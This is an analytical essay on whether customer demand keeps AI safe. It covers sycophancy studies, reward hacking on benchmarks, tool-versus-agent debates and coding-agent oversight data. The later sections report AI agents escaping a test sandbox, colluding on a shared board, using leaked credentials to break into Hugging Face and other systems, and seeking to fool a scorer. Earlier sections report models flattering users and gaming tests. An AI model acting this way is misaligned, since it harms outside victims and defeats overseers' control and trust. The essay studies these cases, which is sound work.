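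Cursor, which sells a coding tool built on several developers' models as well as its own, ran models on public coding benchmarks in both the standard set-up and a stricter one. In one comparison, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 passed 91.2% of tests in the standard set-up and 82.0% in the stricter one. Cursor concluded that reward hacking was far more common in newer, more sophisticated models than in older ones, although OpenAI's GPT models did not show the same increase. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 had the largest gap between the two set-ups on one of the benchmarks, because its standard score reflected access to known fixes as well as coding ability.

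These results measure cheating on benchmarks rather than in customers' projects, but benchmark scores help sell models. A buyer who picks the model with the highest score may be paying for one that scored well by cheating. Cursor's tests help correct this, since a company that resells models has the skill and a reason to look for faults that its customers would miss. Cursor also competes with some of the developers it tests, but its comparison is more believable because it published its own model's poor result.

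Sometimes customers praise behaviour that comes close to reward hacking. In a simulated customer-service task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a way round a policy against modifications, and the benchmark scored this as a failure. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic's comment that "this kind of creative problem solving is exactly what we've heard about" from testers and customers. Anthropic added that the same behaviour could count as reward hacking in other contexts, and found that a more explicit policy stopped it. The customer being served gets what they wanted, but the business whose policy the model evaded may be less pleased, so what the developer fixes depends partly on which of them it hears from.

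### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that customers appeared to like, but withdrew it within days. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's replies on several measures, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. For this update it added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main measure that had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes give a thumbs-up to a reply because it agrees with them, so the training made agreement more likely.

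OpenAI then tested the new version on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. The company's standard evaluations also looked good, though none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive signals from users instead, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had shown that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests looked good.

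Both sides of the dispute can cite this episode. OpenAI repaired an obvious fault in days, without a regulator or an agreement among developers. But the fault came partly from giving customers what they approved of. Experts spotted it before release, but the company overruled them because customers seemed happy. OpenAI responded by giving customers' immediate approval less weight. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

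### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University tested what happens when a developer trains a model to please an audience. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the reasons the audience gave.

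El and Zou tested the trained models on new items and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. The trained models generally won more of the audience, but in 18 of 20 comparisons they also produced harmful content more often, even though El and Zou had told them to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as made of soft silicone, a detail it had invented.

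The absolute changes were often small. With the second method, Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained model's 55.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the pitches were equally good. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches across the 1,024 products tested. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deception, but the two figures come from different training methods. Disinformation rose more in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66% to 4.79%. On the same task, Llama's disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts also became more popular.

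Qwen's sales results also fit badly with the idea that developers trade honesty for sales. After the first kind of training, its pitches won almost no extra sales, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. This suggests that the increase was as much a side effect of the training as a trade-off that the market forces on developers.

El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. So at least some of the persuasive gain carries over to people. El and Zou did not test whether people preferred the descriptions that contained false claims.

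The experiment used small models and simulated buyers, so it does not measure how often a frontier developer's customers would reward deception. It does show that when a model writes deceptive advertisements, the customer who would have to complain is the seller, who may be very happy with the model. The deceived shopper has no contract with the developer and may never learn that a model wrote the advertisement.

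### Do people choose the AI that flatters them?

People usually tell researchers they want AI to be honest. Coelho and Hale found that people in an international survey mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. But Zuckerberg's argument depends on what customers do, and experiments suggest that people often reward sycophancy.

Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed what users had done about 50% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts in which people had asked a Reddit forum whether they behaved badly and the forum had decided that they had. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* recounts one of these posts, whose writer had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree because the park had no bins. The top reply on the forum was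 that the park expected visitors to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up.

The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict, imagined themselves as the person at fault, and read an AI's reply that either supported or criticised them. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight rounds. In both, people who got the sycophantic version felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise or make amends. In the live conversations, they were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

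In both experiments, participants who got the sycophantic version also rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They trusted it 6% to 9% more. In written comments, they called it "objective" and "fair" as often as others described the critical model that way, so many had apparently mistaken flattery for honest advice. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy. Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who did not take part, told KIOS in *AI's a suck up* (2026) that sycophancy keeps people coming back much as social media does, through personalised feedback loops.

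In the live experiment, the researchers instructed the comparison model to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. People may have liked the sycophantic model better only because the other one condemned them, and a developer can make a model honest without making it that harsh. Participants also reported their intentions, which often differ from later behaviour.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) dealt with the first problem by building a neutral model as well as a challenging one. The neutral model gave several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and a second step removed any remaining praise. 500 people each talked briefly about a personal problem with the sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, unlabelled and in random order, then chose which they would most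 like to continue with. They chose the sycophantic model 54.6% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance.

Those who chose the flattering model mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. People who preferred the challenging model were more likely to call its advice objective. The 45.4% who chose the neutral or the challenging model are a large market for a less flattering product. But the result gives no reason to expect that competition would remove flattery from the products the majority chooses.

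Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those given a model had 12 conversations each. The researchers chose topics on which the user was doing or considering something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help somebody. Throughout, people given a sycophantic model rated their conversations as more helpful than people given a neutral one did, and reported stronger intentions to follow the advice. They also felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, although the model kept no memory of earlier conversations.

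This makes OpenAI's plan to rely on long-term satisfaction less reassuring. The study lasted three weeks, longer than the trial that misled OpenAI, and users still preferred to be flattered. They also became slightly less satisfied with the people in their lives, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. A user would find it hard to notice a drop that small, and harder still to trace it to a chatbot. In this respect the chatbot is close to a pure credence good, whose quality customers can't judge even after using it.

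The results probably matter most for companion chatbots, which companies sell for conversation and emotional support. Ibrahim and colleagues used an ordinary GPT-4o model rather than a companion product, so their figures do not measure that market. But being understood is the main thing a companion offers, and it is what the sycophantic model's users valued. A developer that made its companion challenge users more would weaken the product's main attraction.

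Braden Hall and William Hart reached a similar result with a model that nobody had instructed to flatter. They asked 438 people to discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or an ordinary popular model. According to the Korean site Prism Agenda, people enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer, more developed answers. The ordinary model had nearly the same effects as the agreeable one.

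Some of the 2026 evidence is kinder to developers. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave 200 people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss policy questions such as a four-day working week. One version had instructions to put accuracy first, two had instructions to flatter to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. When Naveed and Fain separately tested how well each version kept to the truth under pressure from a user who insisted on a wrong answer, the differences were large:

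| Version | Correct after repeated pressure | Average respect, satisfaction and trust |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | Significantly lower respect and satisfaction than all the others, and lower trust than the ordinary version |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | No significant difference from the flattering versions |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary version |
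| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary version |

On a five-point scale, the accuracy-first version scored about 0.6 lower for satisfaction and 0.5 lower for trust than the ordinary one, after statistical adjustment. But extra flattery brought the developer no benefit. If this holds generally, a company has no commercial reason to make its models more sycophantic than they are, though making them less sycophantic might hurt its business.

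Naveed and Fain did not vary agreement and warmth separately, so participants may have disliked the accurate version's tone rather than the disagreement itself. If so, a developer could sell an honest assistant by making it kinder, and competition would help. In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on emails they had written, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they used. For simple work like this, buyers may lose little by choosing the more pleasant assistant.

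### Flattery was visible, and OpenAI reversed it

The GPT-4o rollback suggests that sycophancy is an obvious fault and that customers can force a developer to fix it. There is good evidence for the first claim. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than others, a very large difference for a psychological study.

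In a news release quoted in HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), Dan Jurafsky of Stanford, one of Cheng's co-authors, said that users know models flatter them but do not realise that this makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". Users who notice the flattery may not mind it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions about ChatGPT, found that some users valued the validation and used the chatbot as an accessible form of therapy. Only about 1.29% of the discussions reported that sycophancy had damaged trust. This is a weak measure of how many customers a developer loses, because people who stop trusting a chatbot may leave without posting about it. But it shows no sign of the mass rejection that Zuckerberg's argument depends on.

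The rollback also left a milder form of the flattery in place. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o. Cheng and colleagues tested a version from November 2024, months before the faulty update, and it was one of the 11 models that sided with users too often. So was GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the rollback. In 2026, the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini that Naveed and Fain tested still agreed with users' stated opinions between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time, on questions where a model that ignored those opinions would have agreed about half the time.

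Customers could not easily have punished OpenAI for ChatGPT's flattery by leaving, because they would probably have found flattery elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues also compared models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, and sycophancy was common among them too.

Developers can reduce sycophancy cheaply. Prism Agenda describes a simulation at the Georgia Institute of Technology in which a single instruction not to merely agree led to 73.8% fewer replies that supported a user's delusions. Such an instruction costs far less than the $50 million repair in the revenue example. If developers still leave their models too agreeable, the reason is more likely to be the approval they would lose than the expense.

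## Do buyers prefer tools that wait for instructions or agents that act alone?

Zuckerberg's argument assumes that customers want AI that does what they ask, but they could ask it either for information or to act for them. Someone planning a trip can ask a tool for a list of flights or tell an agent to book one. The traveller can ignore the list, but the agent may book a flight before anyone checks its choice, so safety depends on the agent's alignment and the controls around it. Competition helps keep people in charge if buyers mostly want tools, but if they want agents, a developer can win customers by removing the need for human approval.

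### The case for tools

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, examined one charity in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). The institute expected powerful AI to be an agent pursuing a built-in goal, and wanted to make sure the goal was a good one. Karnofsky objected that it had neglected a safer design. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings.

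In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would best achieve an aim, given the available data. A tool then explains that action and its likely results to a person, while an agent carries it out. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action and leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky thought people should expect advanced AI to work this way, because practically all software already could.

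He argued that tools were possible and safer, but not that buyers would prefer them. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power and get ahead of rival teams. He replied that such developers would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of "shortsighted greed", and that security measures should stop people from launching unsafe agents. So he wasn't relying on the market to restrain them.

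Eric Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that buyers have their own reason to do without a general agent, because they value AI for the services it provides, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft, and no single service needs every ability. Developers could build many systems, each for a bounded task, including systems that develop new services. In his view, these systems could together do everything a general agent could.

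Drexler's example is cancer research. Other writers had worried that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler would have separate systems model the biology, run experiments and compare proposals, and would leave decisions that affect people to doctors, patients and regulators. He considers human oversight part of the service, since its purpose is to find out what people want.

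He accepts that competition will lead people to delegate some decisions to AI, as in missile guidance and financial trading, where those who wait for a person to decide lose. But he sees little pressure to hand over strategic decisions, which are less urgent and have higher stakes. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person can choose among them quickly.

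The AI services Drexler describes include agents that do bounded tasks, and he writes that no "bright line" separates safe services from unsafe general agents. He also thought someone would probably build general agents unless others actively prevented it. He forecasts that AI will take over the fast, detailed work and people will keep the large decisions, which is a narrower claim than that tools will outcompete agents in the market.

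### Why agents might win

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern answers Karnofsky that people want results more than advice. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route would rather be driven there. Gwern also argues that a person who must approve every action slows the work down, and uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to show how much. Under this law, speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part takes. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, better software can never make the system more than twice as fast. As the software improves, removing the overseer brings a larger gain.

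Letting agents act alone can also remove a safeguard. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that suffered heavy losses, and argues that no firm of its kind could keep many people in the loop and stay profitable. When something goes wrong, staff may struggle to find the problem before the losses mount.

Human approval can also introduce errors. Gwern describes chess contests where people played with help from programs. At first the players chose most of the moves themselves, but later they mainly picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of the human's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

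Gwern adds that acting makes an AI more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own data and experiments learns more efficiently. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict moves from human games, then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Today's frontier models support Gwern's claim only in part, since they get much of their general knowledge from pretraining, before they take any actions.

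An agent can also decline to act, so in principle it should never perform worse than a tool. But this proof holds only with enough training data, and it doesn't account for the consequences of mistakes. Gwern admits that agents can need much more computing power to train, and that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or stop their adoption. He insists only that "the pressure will always be there".

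Gwern and Drexler agree that AI will make fast, routine decisions by itself, but they disagree about how many higher-level decisions people will delegate to it. Sales of agents therefore cannot settle the argument without evidence of which decisions buyers keep for themselves.

### What companies and programmers use

Large companies are adopting agents quickly. In McKinsey's annual survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

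Use within any one part of a business is much lower. Across all 1,719 responses, 12% reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. This is partly because a company counts towards the 40% if it is scaling agents anywhere, and partly because the lower figures include smaller organisations.

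The National cites a similar finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that 88% of organisations used AI in at least one business function, but agent use was in single digits in almost every function. This is probably not independent evidence, because IDM's *McKinsey* reports the same 88% from McKinsey's 2025 survey, which suggests that the Index drew on that survey. If so, the Stanford figures describe 2025. By mid-2026, agent use had reached 10% or more in three functions.

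Low use of agents doesn't show that companies prefer tools, because a company may want agents and not yet be able to use them. Before an agent can do much, staff have to connect it to the company's data, fit it into existing systems and redesign the work around it. The National argues that such changes happen far more slowly than models improve.

Companies also gain a good deal from AI that leaves decisions to people. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports that 80% of McKinsey's respondents saw better individual productivity and 50% had help in making better decisions, which is what Karnofsky wanted from a tool. For most companies, though, these gains had not yet raised earnings, so a seller could still argue that the larger profits will come from letting agents complete tasks themselves.

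Demand for agents is clearest in programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. People who used Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. Programming suits agents unusually well, because automatic tests catch many mistakes and programmers can usually restore an earlier version. The same buyers may be much slower to trust an agent with patient care or payroll.

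### How much freedom users give a coding agent

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic acknowledged in *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026 that this meant "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Some users turned off the checks with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` setting. Anthropic then offered auto mode, in which Claude makes the permission decisions and safeguards check actions before they run. In August the company made auto mode the default for its individual and team plans.

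Customers were impatient with safety checks, so the developer built a different one. This supports Zuckerberg's view that developers will make trustworthy products because customers want them. It also supports Gwern's view, since many customers wanted to stop approving each step and some stopped before a safer alternative existed.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how users' behaviour changed with experience, before auto mode appeared. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had completed 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

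Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every action in advance and step in when something goes wrong. If so, they have changed how they oversee the agent without giving up much oversight. But interruptions could also rise because an agent left to run goes wrong more often before anyone notices. Some users may have disliked the original setting from the start and taken a while to change it.

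Agents do work unattended for long periods, but rarely. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more freedom than users gave them.

In the later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A typical prompt led Claude to take about ten actions, or about 16 in sessions where Claude did most of the planning.

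This finding fits Drexler's forecast well, but it probably understates how much people delegate because Anthropic left out non-interactive use, in which no person messages the agent as it works. Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity. The company also relied on a model to classify who made each decision in the sessions.

Its earlier study included agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of these agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Approving each action becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people least closely supervise the work that is hardest to check. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible, which helps explain why customers accepted looser supervision.

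### When is approval worth its cost?

Suppose a task takes an hour if a person approves every step, and ten minutes if the agent works alone. If the person's time is worth $60 an hour, the 50 extra minutes cost $50. Approval is worth that cost when

p × c × L > $50

where p is the chance that the agent makes a serious mistake during the task, c is the share of those mistakes that the person catches, and L is the loss from each mistake.

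The value of c may be low. The software blog Hyrax, relaying data from Anthropic, reports that testers who reviewed an agent's commands caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The table uses invented losses to show the lowest error rate at which approval is worthwhile, both for a perfect reviewer and for one who catches errors at the testers' average rate.

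| Loss from one mistake | Reviewer catches every mistake | Reviewer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | Never worth it | Never worth it |
| $500 | 10% | 74% |
| $10,000 | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| $1 million | 1 task in 20,000 | About 1 task in 2,700 |

It makes sense for customers to drop step-by-step approval for everyday work. But where one mistake could cost $1 million, even an inattentive reviewer is worth paying for unless the agent is extremely reliable. Buyers' preferences should therefore vary by task, and a single survey figure for agent use won't show much of that variation.

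Faster agents make approval less attractive, as Gwern's argument implies. If the next model does the same work in five minutes, the task takes 55 minutes with approval and five without. The unsupervised agent goes from being six times as fast as the supervised one to 11 times as fast, even though the person reviews as quickly as before.

A customer could instead approve only the plan. If reading it took five minutes and prevented half the mistakes, and each mistake cost $500, the check would pay for itself at an error rate of 2%. Users seem to take plans more seriously than individual permission prompts. Hyrax reports that they reject 39% of plans, whereas Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that they approve 97% of permission prompts. But most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so approving nearly all of them is not necessarily careless. Users may also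 reject a plan because they have changed their minds.

Software can also do some of the checking. Auto mode's classifier, a program that judges whether each command is dangerous, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers reviewed. It missed 116, while the testers missed 910. If auto mode led customers to run about eight times as much work with the same proportion of dangerous commands, roughly as many would get through as when people did the checking.

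Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. The most active programmers may have been the first to adopt it, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference. Anthropic sells the product and supplied the safety data. Auto mode remained optional on its enterprise plan.

These calculations count only the customer's losses. Suppose approving an agent's steps costs the customer $50 a task, and each mistake costs the customer $500 and strangers another $9,500. A customer who catches every mistake would save money by dropping approval once the error rate fell below 10%, but if strangers' losses are counted, approval is worth its cost until the rate falls below 0.5%. At an error rate of 2%, a well-informed customer would still choose the unsupervised agent, because dropping approval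 saves $50 a task and adds an average loss of only $10, while strangers lose an average of $190.

### Replacements for people, or well-behaved agents?

Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, objects to the personal agents that Mark Zuckerberg wants everyone to have. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as saying that Meta's path leads to "human replacement and disempowerment". He wants developers to build "controllable AI tools" instead, and says these could still bring scientific breakthroughs. After AI models hacked other companies in several incidents, he asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far smarter and faster than people.

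Evidence from programming supports part of the claim about replacement. Claude now makes most of the decisions about how to carry out a task, which programmers used to make. But the user's knowledge still matters. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, and Anthropic counted a session as a verified success only if there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached that standard in 15% of sessions, while users with intermediate or greater expertise reached it in 28% to 33%.

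Those users needed to understand the problem more than how to program. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. An accountant who can direct an agent may no longer need to hire a programmer for a small job. The agent then replaces some of the programmer's work, even though the accountant stays fully in charge and would call it a tool.

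Gwern's chess example suggests that even the accountant's role might not last. For years, people contributed a great deal to teams that combined humans and chess programs, until the programs improved enough that human choices did more harm than good. In business, unlike chess, people disagree about what counts as winning, and Drexler's case for human control of strategy depends on that disagreement.

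The main reply to Aguirre is that a well-behaved agent can be both useful and controllable. On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% of its stops are to get approval before acting. Anthropic trains its models to ask such questions. Customers who want an agent to finish a job may still value being asked at the right moments, so developers have a commercial reason to provide this control.

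This reply shows that customers would buy a well-behaved agent, but it leaves open whether developers can keep agents well behaved as they become more capable. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a book that warns against superintelligence, agrees that companies build agents because users want them, but argues that training AI to be more effective also tends to make it act more like an agent, whatever the developer intended. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. If that tendency is general, customers who want only a tool may not be able to buy a highly capable one.

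Aguirre wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development and steer developers towards tools. He does not rely on customers to choose tools on their own. A developer that voluntarily sold only tools would risk losing the programmers who already let an agent work while they do something else.

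## Do market incentives reach AI that no customer is using?

A programmer who dislikes an agent can switch to another, but developers also run many models that nobody outside the company can buy. Some are in training, others are being tested before release, and a few are research models that the developer never means to sell. When one of these misbehaves, no customer gets a bad result or switches to a rival. Zuckerberg's argument can still apply to such a model, but only through people other than its users.

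### Pressure without customers

Buyers of the developer's other products may hear about an accident and go elsewhere. A bank choosing an AI supplier has particular reason to care, because it is about to give the supplier's agents access to its own systems. Staff can object to risky work or resign, and in July more than a thousand of them signed the letter asking for ways to pace development. Victims can demand compensation, and a developer that fears their claims may be more careful.

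Developers also have a commercial reason to correct faults during training, because the model may be on sale in a few months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, one of several signs that it was learning to please whatever graded it. In April Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. This commercial incentive is weaker for a research model that will never become a product.

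Reputation and legal claims work only if somebody discovers the harm and traces it to the developer. Suppose a precaution costs C and lowers the chance of an accident by q. Let d be the chance that an accident becomes public, and H what it would then cost the developer. A developer that counts only its own losses takes the precaution when

q × d × H > C

Suppose, with invented figures, that a precaution costs $20 million and cuts the chance of an accident by 10 percentage points, and that an accident costs the developer $1 billion, but only if it becomes public. If every accident becomes public, the precaution saves the developer an average of $100 million and is well worth buying. If only one in ten does, it saves an average of $10 million, and the developer is better off without it. The victims' losses affect the decision only as far as they raise the developer's own cost from a public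 accident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can find and exploit software weaknesses, partly to decide which safeguards they need before release. In July 2026 it was running one such test, ExploitGym, on several models. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access.

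ExploitGym's creators estimate that many of the tasks were impossible, because nobody can break into 30% to 40% of the target programs in the way the task requires, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

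On 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared system that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents used this message board over the next five days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also found previously unknown flaws in the shared system and used them to reach the internet. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed online and posted them on the board. By the next day, agents were breaking into Hugging Face's servers.

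About 700 agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly took part. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

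Some agents refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's written reasoning about the break-in: "clearly unethical. We won't." Another agent hesitated to harm real systems, but when a third posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automatic scorer, which they believed would check how they got the hidden text. Early reports, such as Fortune's in July (2026), said instead that the agents were looking for solutions to steal from Hugging Face's datasets. But the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task within hours of setting up the board. Their belief about the scorer came from reading the paper describing ExploitGym. OpenAI's version of the test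 made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training. Agents had sometimes earned rewards by cheating, and attempts at more elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI had also trained some agents to work together, and it believes this led others to look for collaborators without permission. The agents also rarely gave up. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

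The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories, and took passwords and a limited amount of internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also broke into an application run by another company's customer, and by 19 July they had taken administrative control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's customers lost no data and its products kept working, so a customer who judged OpenAI only by its service would have had no complaint.

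Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer worried about the safety of its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity, and a day later staff realised that their own agents had probably carried out the attack.

Wijk and colleagues did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. They spent six days at OpenAI, without pay, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the removals they marked. A greater weakness is that they had far too many records to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. They could not rule out that the model misled them.

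### Safeguards for customers, but not for the test

OpenAI's customers use its models with standing instructions, filters against dangerous hacking and software that reviews what agents are about to do. OpenAI had not used these protections in the test. It later found that ChatGPT's standard set-up could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym.

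This is roughly what one would expect if commercial incentives produce safety where customers use the AI. OpenAI had a good reason to leave some protections out of these tests, because a filter that blocks hacking would hide how well a model can hack. That reason does not apply to monitoring. OpenAI already had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

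The same monitoring software did cover many training runs and most of the staff's use of coding agents, neither of which involved customers. OpenAI therefore had some reason to watch its internal models, perhaps because they could damage its own work. Anthropic had a similar gap. By August it was monitoring its internal coding agents, but it admits that this monitoring missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

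### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records, where it found that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. The table lists these cases, an earlier one at OpenAI, and one that a government institute reported.

| What happened | When | Stage | Who was harmed | Who found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | Testing | Organisations that Anthropic has not named | Anthropic, in August |
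| OpenAI agents reached the internet and used other people's Hugging Face accounts | May | Training | The account holders | An OpenAI team saw some disallowed internet access at the time |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target | April to July | Testing | The company, which lost control of passwords and user data | Anthropic, in July |
| Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software | April to July | Testing | The owners of 15 systems that ran it, including a security company | Anthropic, in July |
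| An Anthropic research model broke into a company's application | April to July | Testing | The company | Anthropic, in July |
| Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet | Reported in August | Testing by the UK AI Security Institute | No named victim | The institute |

All six arose outside customer use, as did the attack on Hugging Face and the September case in which an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot. OpenAI agents also hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The report does not specify what stage of development or use those agents were in.

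The pattern partly reflects where developers looked. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. It later widened the search to about 481 million records from tests, training and other internal work, and found nothing else as serious. Internal records cannot show how often agents harm strangers while working for customers. In hacking tests, developers also tell the model to attack something, which few customers do. Still, the eight cases show that AI can harm outsiders before anyone has bought it.

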